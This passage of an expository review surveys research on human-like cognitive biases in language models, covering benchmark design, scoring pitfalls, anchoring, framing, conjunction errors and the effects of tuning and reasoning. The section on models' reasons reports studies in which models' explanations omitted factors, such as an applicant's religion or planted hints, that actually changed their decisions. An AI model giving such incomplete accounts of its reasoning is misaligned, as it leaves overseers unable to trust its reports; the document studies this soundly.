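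Kraishan made 12,350 calls but had only five questions for each bias. The analysis therefore averages the answers to each question and treats those averages, rather than the individual calls, as the observations. This is the right method, but with only five observations per bias, the study could easily miss a moderate bias.

The remedy is to write more questions. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) uses 220 scenarios written by psychologists for eight biases, and varies them through templates to collect more than 2.8 million responses. Variations help show whether a result depends on the wording, but new scenarios are better because any peculiarity of an original scenario is likely to appear in all its variations.

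### Noise that looks like bias

Some researchers take the absolute value of each score to measure how far a model moves in either direction, but this makes noise look like bias. Suppose a model's answers on the 11-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 and the manipulation has no effect. With ten samples per version, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2²/10 + 2²/10) = 0.89 points, or 0.089 after division by 10. Over many questions, positive and negative scores cancel out and the average is about zero. Absolute values can't cancel out, so their average is 0.089 × √(2/π), or about 0.07, even though the model has no bias.

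The effect is much larger with single answers. Malberg and colleagues included a program that chose options at random. Its average signed score was close to zero for the biases they tested, but its average unsigned score was 0.54, which would rank it as more biased than any of the 20 language models.

Dropping the sign also hides the direction of a shift. Huang, Bie and colleagues take the absolute value of the anchoring index because a few questions gave negative results. A question can therefore count as anchored even if the high anchor lowered the estimates, the opposite of what happens in people. Their measure for irrelevant numbers averages the relative difference between paired answers with and without the anchor, again ignoring the sign. A model that gave 8 or 12 kilograms at random for the pelican would average 0.21, just above their threshold of 0.2. They also require a statistically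 significant difference, which would exclude most such cases.

Signed averages can also mislead, since a model that scores 0.3 on half the questions and −0.3 on the other half averages zero. A tester should therefore report both signed and unsigned scores, and estimate how much of the unsigned score is noise. One way is to ask the control version in two separate batches and score them against each other as if one contained the manipulation. The resulting unsigned score is noise. In the example above, a hundred times as many samples would reduce that noise to about 0.007.

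### Choosing the test after seeing the results

These decisions let a researcher search for a striking result. Vaccaro (2026) demonstrated this with anchoring in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. Vaccaro combined nine models, three sets of background instructions, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for extreme answers. This produced 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. The anchoring index ranged from below zero to above 1, while the usual human range is 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring by choosing among the versions.

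Each version covers a single model and a single question, so some of this range reflects real differences between models and questions. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and draws no conclusion about whether language models anchor. The exercise is still a good reason to distrust a result from one model and one wording.

Researchers can also try several versions of an experiment on people, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many. Another version of a language-model test takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, exact prompts, model versions and planned analysis before collecting the data. They also disclose how many prompts they tried while designing the test, since they may have kept the one that gave the answer they expected.

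### How Malberg and colleagues built their benchmark

Malberg and colleagues overcame the shortage of questions by generating them automatically for a large benchmark, or standard set of tests. They began with a published chart of 188 cognitive biases and ranked the biases by how many works on management mentioned them. They took the top 30, dropped three that they couldn't test on a language model and two that duplicated others, and added the next five on the list.

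The researchers wrote a pair of templates for each bias, based on the psychological literature, with gaps for the details. They had GPT-4o list eight typical managers in each of 25 industry groups and invent a decision for each manager, which gave 200 scenarios. In one, a clinical operations manager at a drug company decides whether to go ahead with the last phase of a trial. The researchers read all 200 and regenerated the scenarios for three industry groups where they had found something implausible.

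GPT-4o then filled the gaps in the templates to suit each scenario. Where both versions had the same gap, the program filled it once and copied the text to the other version, so that the two would differ only in the manipulation. A separate program chose numbers such as the 87 in the budget question. There were five tests for each combination of the 200 scenarios and 30 biases, or 30,000 in total.

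The researchers checked 300 tests by hand, ten for each bias, and found three with flaws that could affect the result. Seven biases had instructions that a program could check, such as a ban on including numbers. GPT-4o had followed them every time for four biases and in 96.7 to 99.6 per cent of cases for the other three. When a model takes the test, it first reasons freely about the options, and then a second prompt extracts its choice.

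These checks show that GPT-4o filled in the templates properly, but it is doubtful that every template measures an error. In the test for survivorship bias, the habit of looking only at successes, the control version might state that 93 per cent of good suppliers and 92 per cent of bad ones hold a certain certificate. The other version gives only the figure for good suppliers. In both versions, the model must then rate how important the certificate is for telling good suppliers from bad. The two figures together show that it is almost useless, but somebody who has seen only the first could reasonably rate it higher. Because the two versions contain different information, a shift in the rating between them need not be a bias.

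The budget question is better, because the manager can learn little about the right budget from a question about 87 per cent. The results are therefore worth reading one bias at a time, alongside the templates. GPT-4o also took the test it had helped write, but Malberg and colleagues thought this gave it little advantage because the templates restricted what it could add.

### Why the model's reasons are not enough

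Reading a model's explanation would take much less work than asking every question in two versions, but the explanation may be incomplete. If the explanation for a refused loan mentions only income and debt, other factors may still have affected the decision.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models for bias in deciding loan, job and university applications. One experiment changed a single sentence about the applicant's religion and kept the finances identical. Across 2,500 applications, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the change reversed its decision, it cited religion as a reason in only 12.4 per cent of responses. For one applicant, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the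 other. Each explanation gave a plausible financial reason, so reading only one would not have revealed the bias.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering have the same weakness. Kraishan cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which such models usually did not mention the hints that had influenced them.

Explanations can still reveal a bias. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the models' explanations included many other features that affected their decisions. But an explanation cannot show that there is no bias, so the tester has to compare decisions. The same limit applies when Butler's superintelligence reports that all is well, because that report is also an explanation from the machine.

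### Looking for biases nobody has listed

The tests described so far mostly start from a list of human errors. Testing for unfamiliar biases requires another way to choose what to test for. Arcuschin and colleagues gave a language model 30 applications for each task and asked it which features might affect a decision. They did not show it the decisions, so it couldn't pick out chance patterns in them. It suggested some features that earlier researchers had not examined, including how formally an applicant writes and whether a job applicant speaks Spanish.

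The second requirement is a way to produce matched pairs for any feature. A language model wrote two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and a second model removed features whose versions also differed in some other way. This filter is imperfect. In one loan application, the first model gave a Hindu affiliation to someone called Miguel Garcia, and a lender's model might respond to the unusual combination of name and religion instead of the religion itself.

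The test also has to allow for the number of features tested. Arcuschin and colleagues count only the applications on which the decision flips. Say a feature flips the decision on 60 of 1,000 applications, with 40 approved only when the feature is present and 20 only when it is absent. The feature then raises the approval rate by 2 percentage points. If it had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about 1 per cent of the time, so a tester who tries 100 irrelevant features should expect about one such result by chance. The researchers therefore divide the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of features they test. For 100 features the threshold is 0.05 per cent, and a split of 40 to 20 would not pass.

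Testing combinations of features takes far more decisions. A file with 50 features has 19,600 possible sets of three. If decisions flipped in the same proportions as before, meeting the threshold for testing all those sets would take roughly 3,300 applications per set. Each application needs two decisions, so the whole search would take about 130 million decisions. A tester would have to begin with the sets that seemed most likely to matter, and could miss an unexpected one.

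The model that suggests which features to test learned from human writing, so it may never suggest one that no human would notice. Consistency checks can reveal errors without anyone first suspecting a particular feature. If neither player in a chess game can still castle, the mirror image of a position is worth exactly as much as the original. A program that rates the two differently has made an error, even if no one can say which feature caused it. Similarly, a forecaster should never rate an event as more likely to happen by 2028 than by 2030. Testers need repeated samples here too, because random variation can make two answers disagree.

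Once a search finds a feature that shifts decisions, people have to judge whether it should. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic shift a bias, without implying that it is unfair or mistaken. For example, a preference for applicants who speak Spanish is sensible if the job involves Spanish-speaking customers.

Comparing a program's answers to different versions of the same case will not expose an error that affects every version equally. An insurance program that puts the fraud rate at 20 per cent when the true rate is 2 will do so whatever the colour of the claim's folder. To find that error, somebody has to investigate a random sample of claims and count the fraudulent ones.

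## Which human biases language models show, and where they come from

In 2024, Malberg and colleagues tested 20 language models on their 30,000 paired questions and found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models. Most of the average scores were positive, which means the answers usually shifted in the same direction as people's. The models came from eight developers and ranged from about 1 billion to more than 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

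### Biases in the human direction

Information bias, the habit of seeking information that can't affect the decision, had the highest average score at 0.54. Framing averaged 0.41 and anchoring 0.39. Loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, averaged 0.33. (These averages include the program that chose at random, so the models' own are about a twentieth higher.)

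Nineteen of the 20 models had a positive score for anchoring, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had the highest, 0.67. Favouritism towards one's own group was much less consistent. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.00, while OpenAI's smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.63. A buyer can therefore infer little about a particular model's favouritism from how language models behave in general.

GPT-4o scored 0.59 for self-serving bias, people's habit of taking credit for successes and blaming circumstances for failures. The benchmark's prompt told the model to suppose that it was a manager, so GPT-4o may have been imitating how a manager would answer. In that case, the score is not evidence of its opinion of itself, and doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's argument that a designed mind would be no more likely to slant its beliefs in its own favour than in a tadpole's. The same doubt applies to the other 29 biases, since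 an accurate imitation of a person would include that person's biases.

*The Bias is in the Details* covers more models (45) but only eight biases. The newest models came out in the first half of 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The survey measures how often a model gives the answer a biased person would give, rather than comparing its answers to two versions of a question. The rate ranged from 17.8 per cent for o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, to 57.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

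Without a control version, it is hard to tell bias from guessing. The survey's framing example has two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11 per cent mortality rate and the other with an 83 per cent success rate. A program choosing at random would pick the second surgeon, who has the worse record, half the time and look very biased. So the 57.3 per cent may mean only that a tiny model understood little of the text.

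Some of the scoring is also doubtful. One question asked whether Benjamin or James was more likely to be a photographer. Benjamin had tattoos and a baggy designer shirt, and James wore formal clothes. Google's Gemma 2 9B chose Benjamin, with the caveat that there is no definitive link between clothes and jobs. The survey counts this as biased because the approved answer was "It could be either". But the question was who was more likely, and if photographers dress like Benjamin even slightly more often than other people do, the answer is Benjamin. The models did worst on this kind of question (even o4-mini gave the "biased" answer 28 per cent of the time), and some of those answers were probably well reasoned.

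The results for anchoring and framing are easier to believe. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models of early 2025, each gave the anchored answer about 21 per cent of the time. On framing, GPT-4.1 gave the biased answer in 19 per cent of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 25 per cent and o4-mini in 6 per cent.

*CogBias*, by Huang and colleagues (April 2026), found smaller effects on judgement. The biases it groups under that heading shifted the three models' answers by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. In another part of the test, the order of the options again mattered, with 30 to 66 per cent of the models' choices depending on it.

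### Tracing the shift to the anchor

Valencia-Clavijo tried to find out which part of a question produces anchoring. The six models studied were old and small, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, and none had been further trained as an assistant. With anchors of 10 and 65, the models' estimates rose by a median of 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 points for people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The anchoring index was therefore 0.13 for the models and 0.36 for the people, though they answered different questions.

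Each prompt had four parts: a scene, such as a spinner stopping; a question about whether the true percentage was above or below some number; a request for an estimate; and the number. Valencia-Clavijo deleted these parts in every possible combination, 16 in all, and each time recorded the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) of every answer from 0 to 100 per cent. The contribution of the number to any one answer is

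β = (1/8) × Σ [v(S with the number) − v(S)]

where v is the log-probability of that answer and S runs through the eight combinations of the other three parts. This is called a Banzhaf value, after John Banzhaf, who devised it to measure how much power a voter has.

Valencia-Clavijo then averaged the anchor's contributions over all 101 answers and compared the high anchor with the low one. In Gemma-2B and Phi-2, the average was usually larger with the high anchor. In GPT-Neo-125M it was often smaller, even though the high anchor raised that model's estimates. Valencia-Clavijo concludes that the size of the shift in estimates and the anchor's contribution are different aspects of a model's sensitivity.

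A simpler explanation is that an average over all the answers can't show whether the anchor favours high answers over low ones. Suppose only two answers are possible, 20 and 60 per cent. A low anchor adds 1 to the log-probability of "20 per cent" and nothing to that of "60 per cent", while a high anchor does the opposite. The average contribution is 0.5 in both cases, so this method would show no change, even though the model's estimate is higher with the high anchor. Tracing the shift would require comparing the anchor's contribution to the high answers with its contribution to the low ones. The experiment does establish that a plain text predictor anchors before anyone has trained it to be helpful, which matters for where the bias comes from.

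### Biases that are missing or reversed

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs, hardly appeared in several of the better models. GPT-4o scored 0.00 on Malberg and colleagues' test. In *The Bias is in the Details*, GPT-4.1 gave the biased answer in 0.8 per cent of cases, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave it in nearly 14 per cent.

These tests may be too easy. In one example, a patient assumes he has flu, a doctor sees possible signs of strep throat, and the question is which medicine the patient should request. The question already includes the contrary evidence, so a model could pass such a test and still, in a long conversation, look only for facts that support what its user has been saying.

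GPT-4o's score for escalation of commitment was also low, at 0.12. In Staw's experiment, the business students who put more money into a failing division had made the first investment themselves, whereas GPT-4o had only read that it had made one. The score may therefore understate the bias in a model that has actually spent a week on a plan.

On average, two results ran strongly in the opposite direction from the human bias. GPT-4o scored −0.43 on status-quo bias, people's preference for leaving things as they are, and −0.84 on the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Malberg and colleagues interpret both results as a preference for change.

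A reversed bias can do as much damage as the original. If a company has two equally good suppliers, a manager who always switches costs it more than one who never does. A rule that made officials reconsider old arrangements would only worsen the decisions of a model that already favours switching. It is less clear that reversing the disposition effect does harm, because selling losing shares is often wise where investors can set the losses against tax. The models' training data presumably also includes a lot of advice against holding on to losing shares. They may have learned to correct for this human bias without having it, but nobody has tested this.

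### Conjunction errors

In the spring of 2023, Suri, Slater and colleagues asked ChatGPT and 20 people to choose whether a woman was an artist or an artist who likes to read (*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, 2023). ChatGPT chose the longer description in 18 of 20 trials, and 10 of the 20 people also chose it. But all 20 trials used the same question.

Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, ran a more revealing series of tests on GPT-4-Turbo, with 100 trials of each. When they changed only Linda's name in the puzzle, the model never made the error. They then had another copy of the model invent women with a job and a hobby, and write a short paragraph that reflected the hobby. GPT-4-Turbo had to say whether the writer was more likely to have the job, or to have the job and like the hobby. It chose the second option 73 per cent of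 the time. When they asked instead which of two women had written the paragraph, one described by her job and the other by her job and hobby, it chose the second woman 96 per cent of the time.

In the next test, GPT-4-Turbo chose between "a Large Language Model" and a specific model as the writer of the paragraph. It preferred "GPT-3" in 58 per cent of trials and "GPT-4" in 54 per cent. It never preferred GPT-2, GPT-5, which did not yet exist, or rival models too new to be in its training data. We would expect this pattern if the model judges by resemblance, because a fluent paragraph looks like the work of GPT-3 or GPT-4, not of GPT-2 or a model the reader has never heard of.

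The rates of 73 and 96 per cent should be discounted somewhat. The questions didn't add "whether or not she likes the hobby", so the model may have read the shorter description as excluding the hobby, as Loosemore said people do with Linda. It may also have picked the more informative description because it was trained to be helpful. Mukherjee and Chang didn't give these questions to people, so we can't tell from the figures whether the model makes this error more often than people do. They do show that its perfect score on Linda came from recognising the puzzle.

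*Analyzing Large language models chatbots* (2024) supports this, since the chatbots it tested identified the conjunction fallacy only in versions of the Linda problem. Sometimes they named the fallacy, explained the rule and then gave the wrong answer. All these rates come from 2023 and 2024 models, so they shouldn't be taken as the error rate of a model in use in late 2026.

### Shortcuts that save effort and shortcuts copied from people

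Mukherjee and Chang distinguish two ways a machine could come to use a human shortcut. In instrumental use, the machine learns in training to use the shortcut when a full analysis would require too many resources or when accuracy matters little. They imagine a small system that learns 100-dimensional chess and has to rely on rules of thumb, and a large one that learns noughts and crosses and can always play perfectly. In mimetic absorption, the machine picks up the shortcut from human writing and human feedback, whether or not it saves resources.

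If the machine takes a shortcut to save computation, it should do so more often as problems get harder and less often when it has more resources. If it copied the shortcut from people, Mukherjee and Chang expect the shortcut to appear everywhere and at random, regardless of difficulty. "At random" seems wrong, because a good copy of human writing would contain errors only where people make them. A better sign of copying is a human error that doesn't save the machine any computation.

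The conjunction error seems to fit that description. A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each word it writes, so answering "2" takes no less calculation than answering "1". Mukherjee and Chang therefore attribute the error to absorption. One could reply that training has to fit everything into a fixed number of parameters, and that a general habit of judging by resemblance may need fewer of them than a rule about nested categories. If so, the error saved space during training, and measuring how much calculation the finished model does would not reveal that.

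Their evidence for instrumental use comes from a game called the beauty contest. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, say 0.9. Nobody should pick more than 90, since the average can't be above 100. If all the players see this, nobody should pick more than 81, and so on. After n rounds of such reasoning, the highest sensible number is

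100 × 0.9ⁿ

which falls to 31.4 after 11 rounds and 6.5 after 26. With endless rounds it falls to zero, and that is the answer textbooks give. Mukherjee and Chang told each model to stop after a stated number of rounds and said that the other players were copies of it with the same instructions. A model that did the arithmetic would usually pick something well above zero, while one that took the shortcut would just say zero.

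At 11 rounds, GPT-4's average pick was 8.62 and GPT-4-Turbo's was 26.81. Mukherjee and Chang attribute the difference to resources, because GPT-4-Turbo could take in 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and GPT-4 only 8,192. But the whole calculation fit in an answer of about 3,000 words, which both models could write. The two models also differed in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resources.

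An average can also look right by accident. At 26 rounds GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.35, about where a careful player might end up. But more than 55 per cent of its picks were 0.1 or lower, which means it was mostly taking the shortcut. The rest must have averaged more than 9, above the highest sensible number.

Mukherjee and Chang also told the models they could write more than 3,000 words, and report no consistent effect. That is true of GPT-4-Turbo, but with the fraction at 0.9, GPT-4's average rose in all six conditions, from 8.62 to 27.19 at 11 rounds. This is better evidence for instrumental use than the comparison they rely on, because it shows a single model taking the shortcut less when told it could write at length.

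They argue that the models learned to answer zero from explanations of the game and not from humans. But people wrote those explanations. A model may stop doing the arithmetic when it becomes too difficult, and the answer it then gives comes from its training text. So difficulty and training text can both explain the same error.

*Humans in Humans Out* (2023) describes 61 problems drawn from a theory of how people reason. The theory predicts the errors people will make on them, and experiments had confirmed some of these errors. GPT-3 gave human-like wrong answers to 18 per cent of the problems, and GPT-4, a far more capable model, to 34 per cent. This rise supports the view that models copy biases from people, because if they used shortcuts only to save scarce resources, the more capable model should have needed fewer. Part of the rise, however, may be due to GPT-3 more often making errors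 that no person would make.

### What tuning adds

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text (pretraining), which produces a base model. They then tune it, either on examples of requests with good answers (instruction tuning) or by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. A human bias could enter during pretraining or tuning.

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their tuned versions on three biases. The first is the certainty effect. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with every probability divided by four, so people with both preferences violate independence, a condition for maximising expected utility.

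The second is belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. All diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, but it doesn't follow that some diamonds are transparent, because the transparent gems might all be other stones. People are more likely to accept this argument than the same argument about made-up things called zints and thades.

The researchers scored each bias as the difference between two shares. If a model picked the tempting option in 90 per cent of the questions designed to tempt it and 70 per cent of the control questions, it scored 0.2. The scores before and after tuning were:

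| Base model and tuned version | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, text-davinci-003 | 0.00, 0.67 | 0.00, 0.21 | 0.04, 0.65 |
| T5, Flan-T5 | 0.09, 0.17 | −0.03, 0.50 | 0.03, 0.39 |
| Mistral, Mistral-Instruct | 0.03, 0.29 | 0.01, 0.26 | 0.05, 0.31 |

Every score rose, although the rise in T5's certainty effect was small enough to be due to chance. Results for the third bias, the decoy effect, were mixed. In this effect, adding a third phone that is plainly worse than one of the two on offer makes the better phone of that pair more popular. Some tuned models showed this effect, while others showed the reverse. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product nearly every time even without a decoy, so adding one could only lower its score.

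Tuning may have created the biases, or it may have made the models competent enough to show biases they had already absorbed. A base model may show no bias only because it can't do the task. When choosing between phones, GPT-3 picked the last one listed almost every time, and a model that ignores the prices can't be swayed by a decoy. Similarly, a model that can't tell a valid argument from an invalid one will do equally badly whether the argument is about diamonds or "zints" (an invented word), and so show no belief bias. Across the three GPT-3 versions, accuracy on the logic questions and bias rose together.

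Tuning can also reduce a bias. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of openly available models, reports that all of them favoured the first answer option in the prompt, but the tuned versions did so less than the base ones. In these experiments, tuning weakened a crude preference for a position in a list, while human-like errors that depend on the meaning of a question became stronger.

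### Swapping the tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) finetuned two base models on each other's data to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. It used OLMo-7B and T5-11B because their developers had published both the data and the method. Of the two finetuning datasets, Tulu-2 consists mainly of conversations with an assistant, and Flan collects examples from more than a thousand language tasks.

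The researchers tuned each of two pretrained models on each of two datasets. They ran each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which change such things as the order of the examples. They scored every tuned model on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. Models tuned on the same data should have similar scores across the biases if the biases come from that data, while models with the same pretrained base should have similar scores if the biases come from pretraining.

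The base model mattered more than the tuning data. The average distance between two models' score lists was 1.18 if they shared a base and 1.33 if they didn't. It was 1.24 if they shared tuning data and 1.28 if they didn't, hardly different from the 1.25 and 1.27 obtained by grouping the models at random. When the analysis was repeated on versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned, those also grouped by base model.

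Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases mainly originate in pretraining, but their results support a narrower claim. Models with different bases were only 12 per cent further apart than models with the same base, so most of the variation was among models that shared a base. When the researchers repeated the original tuning three times and averaged the runs, the 32 scores matched those of the developers' own tuned model only loosely, with a correlation of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A developer who retrains a model with the same recipe therefore can't assume that the old bias test results still hold.

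The tuning method may also have exaggerated the base model's influence. To save money, the researchers mostly used a technique called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Full retraining might have erased more of what the base model had learned. The later check on Llama 2 and Mistral eases this worry, since those models had been fully retrained, but it covered only a handful of models.

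The two studies suggest that tuning brings out the biases and that the base model has more influence than tuning over which ones appear. But after its developers tuned it, OLMo scored −0.13 on the certainty effect and −0.32 on belief bias for valid arguments, the opposite of the human direction, while tuned T5 scored 0.17 and 0.50. Most of the OLMo versions stayed negative after the swap, and most of the T5 versions stayed positive. If models simply copied the errors in human writing, two models trained on enormous amounts of it should not have scores with opposite signs.

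### How much of the earlier argument survives

Language models show anchoring, framing effects and conjunction errors, even though they have no adrenaline and no ancestors who won power by sincerely overrating themselves. The argument that a designed mind would lack human biases assumes that such a mind need not contain the causes of those biases, and that nothing else would produce the same errors. Language models do not contradict the first assumption, but the second is false, at least for models that learned from human text.

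Developers wanted a machine that could write and answer questions, and the cheapest way to get one was to train it on what people had written. The machine learned human errors along with the skills, so programmers didn't have to mistake those errors for wisdom and build them in deliberately, as one of Yudkowsky's readers had expected. Yudkowsky's claim that an AI "need not" share human biases was about what a designer could do, and it may still be right, but it was wrong as a forecast of the first AIs that people would put to work in offices.

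However, a model can learn a bias from human text without copying human mistakes. In perfectly accurate reference books, numbers in the same passage tend to be of similar size, since a page about villages gives small populations and a page about capitals gives large ones. A model that learned this pattern from such books alone would estimate higher after reading a high number. It might do so even when the number came from a roulette wheel, which would be anchoring.

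GPT-2 and the other base models that Valencia-Clavijo tested could have acquired their anchoring in this way, or by copying people who anchor. No experiment described here distinguishes between these explanations. Itzhak and colleagues swapped only the tuning data, and their two base models differed in design and size as well as in pretraining data. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by training two identical models from scratch, one on accurate text and one on text by people who anchor. Itzhak and colleagues ruled out pretraining their own models because of the cost.

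In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. If machines acquire human biases only by copying people, a system like that should have none of them. But if some biases come from working with limited resources, it could still share a few, as the insurance program did when it anchored on the previous claim despite never having read any text. Mukherjee and Chang also suggest, without offering an experiment to support it, that neural networks respond to the similarity between things, much as people do when they judge by resemblance, and so might make errors like the one about Linda whatever they learn from.

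Such a system couldn't take most of the tests in this section, because it has no language. It would also be hard to use as an administrator, because administrators have to read applications, rules and complaints. Once developers train it on those documents, or reward it for decisions that human officials approve of, it can pick up people's errors. Training it only on text written by another language model wouldn't prevent this, because that model learned from people.

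## Whether capability, longer reasoning or correction removes the biases

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgement and expect slower thought to override them. If the same holds for machines, then models that write out intermediate steps before they answer (reasoning models) should be less biased than models that answer at once. Kraishan published a test of this prediction in October 2026.

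### Thirty questions with and without reasoning

Kraishan took 30 questions from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, confirmation bias and availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind). Seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba answered them. Each reasoning model had a counterpart that answered directly. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with reasoning switched off. Kraishan limited reasoning to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens and asked each version of a question ten times at every setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

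The reasoning models were no less biased. On average, their answers shifted by 0.031 of the scale more than their counterparts' did, ignoring direction. A gap at least that large would arise about 16 per cent of the time if reasoning had no effect (p = .157). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.010 to 0.074, so any overall benefit from reasoning on these questions was small. Reasoning could still have reduced one bias without lowering the average, since framing and loss aversion account for about half of it. The average also counts noise as bias, so it would rise if reasoning merely made a model's answers more varied.

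Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the shifts either, but the models did not reason for very long. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens per call, whichever limit Kraishan set. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged between 437 and 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged between 1,300 and 1,600 and often exceeded the lowest limit. The experiment therefore compares no reasoning with a little reasoning, and provides no evidence about a model that works on one decision for an hour.

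The bias scores, averaged over all the models and settings, were:

| Bias | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |

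Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the human direction. After a correction for testing six biases, only anchoring and framing differed reliably from zero. The framing score was negative, meaning that the description that attracts people made the models less likely to choose an option, so an auditor who checked only for the human error would miss the effect.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Malberg and colleagues, whose models averaged 0.41 for framing and 0.33 for loss aversion on the same benchmark. Kraishan notes that the newer study used later models, fewer questions and repeated sampling. He also suggests that training models to give "rational" answers may have overcorrected their biases.

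Kraishan also argues that a chance selection of questions would not have made four biases negative in all seven models. But every model answered the same five questions per bias, so an oddity in those questions could affect all seven alike. A mistake in handling the benchmark's reversed scales could do the same. Running one of Malberg and colleagues' older models through the new procedure would help settle this. Until someone does, the anchoring result is the safer of the two, because other studies agree with it.

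The study is also limited by its models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which date from 2025 and were well behind the leading systems when it appeared.

### Haggling over a price

Better evidence about the effect of reasoning comes from a simulated market. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one language model sell a product to another. They used 161 products from an online classifieds site and ran two negotiations per product in each condition. In one condition they instructed the seller to open above its target price, and in another the buyer also knew that the seller would do this.

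They measured the buyer's result on a scale that gives 1 for paying its target price and 0 for paying the most it should accept:

buyer's utility = (highest acceptable price − price paid) / (highest acceptable price − target price)

For one apartment the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. The researchers put the highest acceptable price 70 per cent of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's, or $2,244 here. A loss of 0.1 in utility on this apartment is therefore about $71. The high opening offer cost the buyers the following amounts of utility, compared with negotiations without one:

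| Buyer | Buyer not warned | Buyer warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. This holds for QwQ, which Alibaba built from Qwen2.5, but OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o until it was warned. Reasoning seems to have helped o1 use the warning, but not to have protected it beforehand.

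Unlike a number on a wheel of fortune, a high opening offer tells the buyer something about what the seller hopes to get. A seller that starts high may also concede less, so part of the loss may not come from the buyer's judgement. Still, when QwQ was warned, it lost nothing on average to sellers that opened high, so the loss was avoidable.

According to Kraishan, *The Bias is in the Details* found that the reasoning models QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models but did not do comparably better on other biases. That survey counted only human-like errors, so a model with a reversed framing effect would look resistant. The result is therefore compatible with Kraishan's own finding.

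Huang and colleagues tested anchoring with questions about fjords and pelicans and found it least often in reasoning models. Of the several corrections they compared, reasoning reduced anchoring the most, but none eliminated it.

### More capable models

Some errors fade as models improve. Kraishan cites a 2023 study by Hagendorff and colleagues, which found that intuitive errors present in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

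One of Jhang's experiments looked for base-rate neglect, people's habit of judging from the evidence in front of them and forgetting how common the thing is to begin with. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 per cent of cases but also flags 10 per cent of healthy people. The chance that somebody who tests positive has the disease is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8.3 per cent

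All the models came close to the right answers when the question set out the numbers, even Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a home computer. People often give a far higher figure. In another experiment, Sonnet 5.5 and Flash on average avoided the conjunction error, rating an unlikely statement as less probable when a fitting detail was added.

Anchoring also differed greatly between models. Jhang asked factual questions after showing a number from a random generator, either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. The anchoring index was 0.95 for Qwen3-8B and 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model from OpenAI. But the test wasn't fair for GPT-6.1 Sol and Flash, which could recall too many of the answers. Recall removes the need to estimate, but it won't help a model set a budget for a service that doesn't exist yet.

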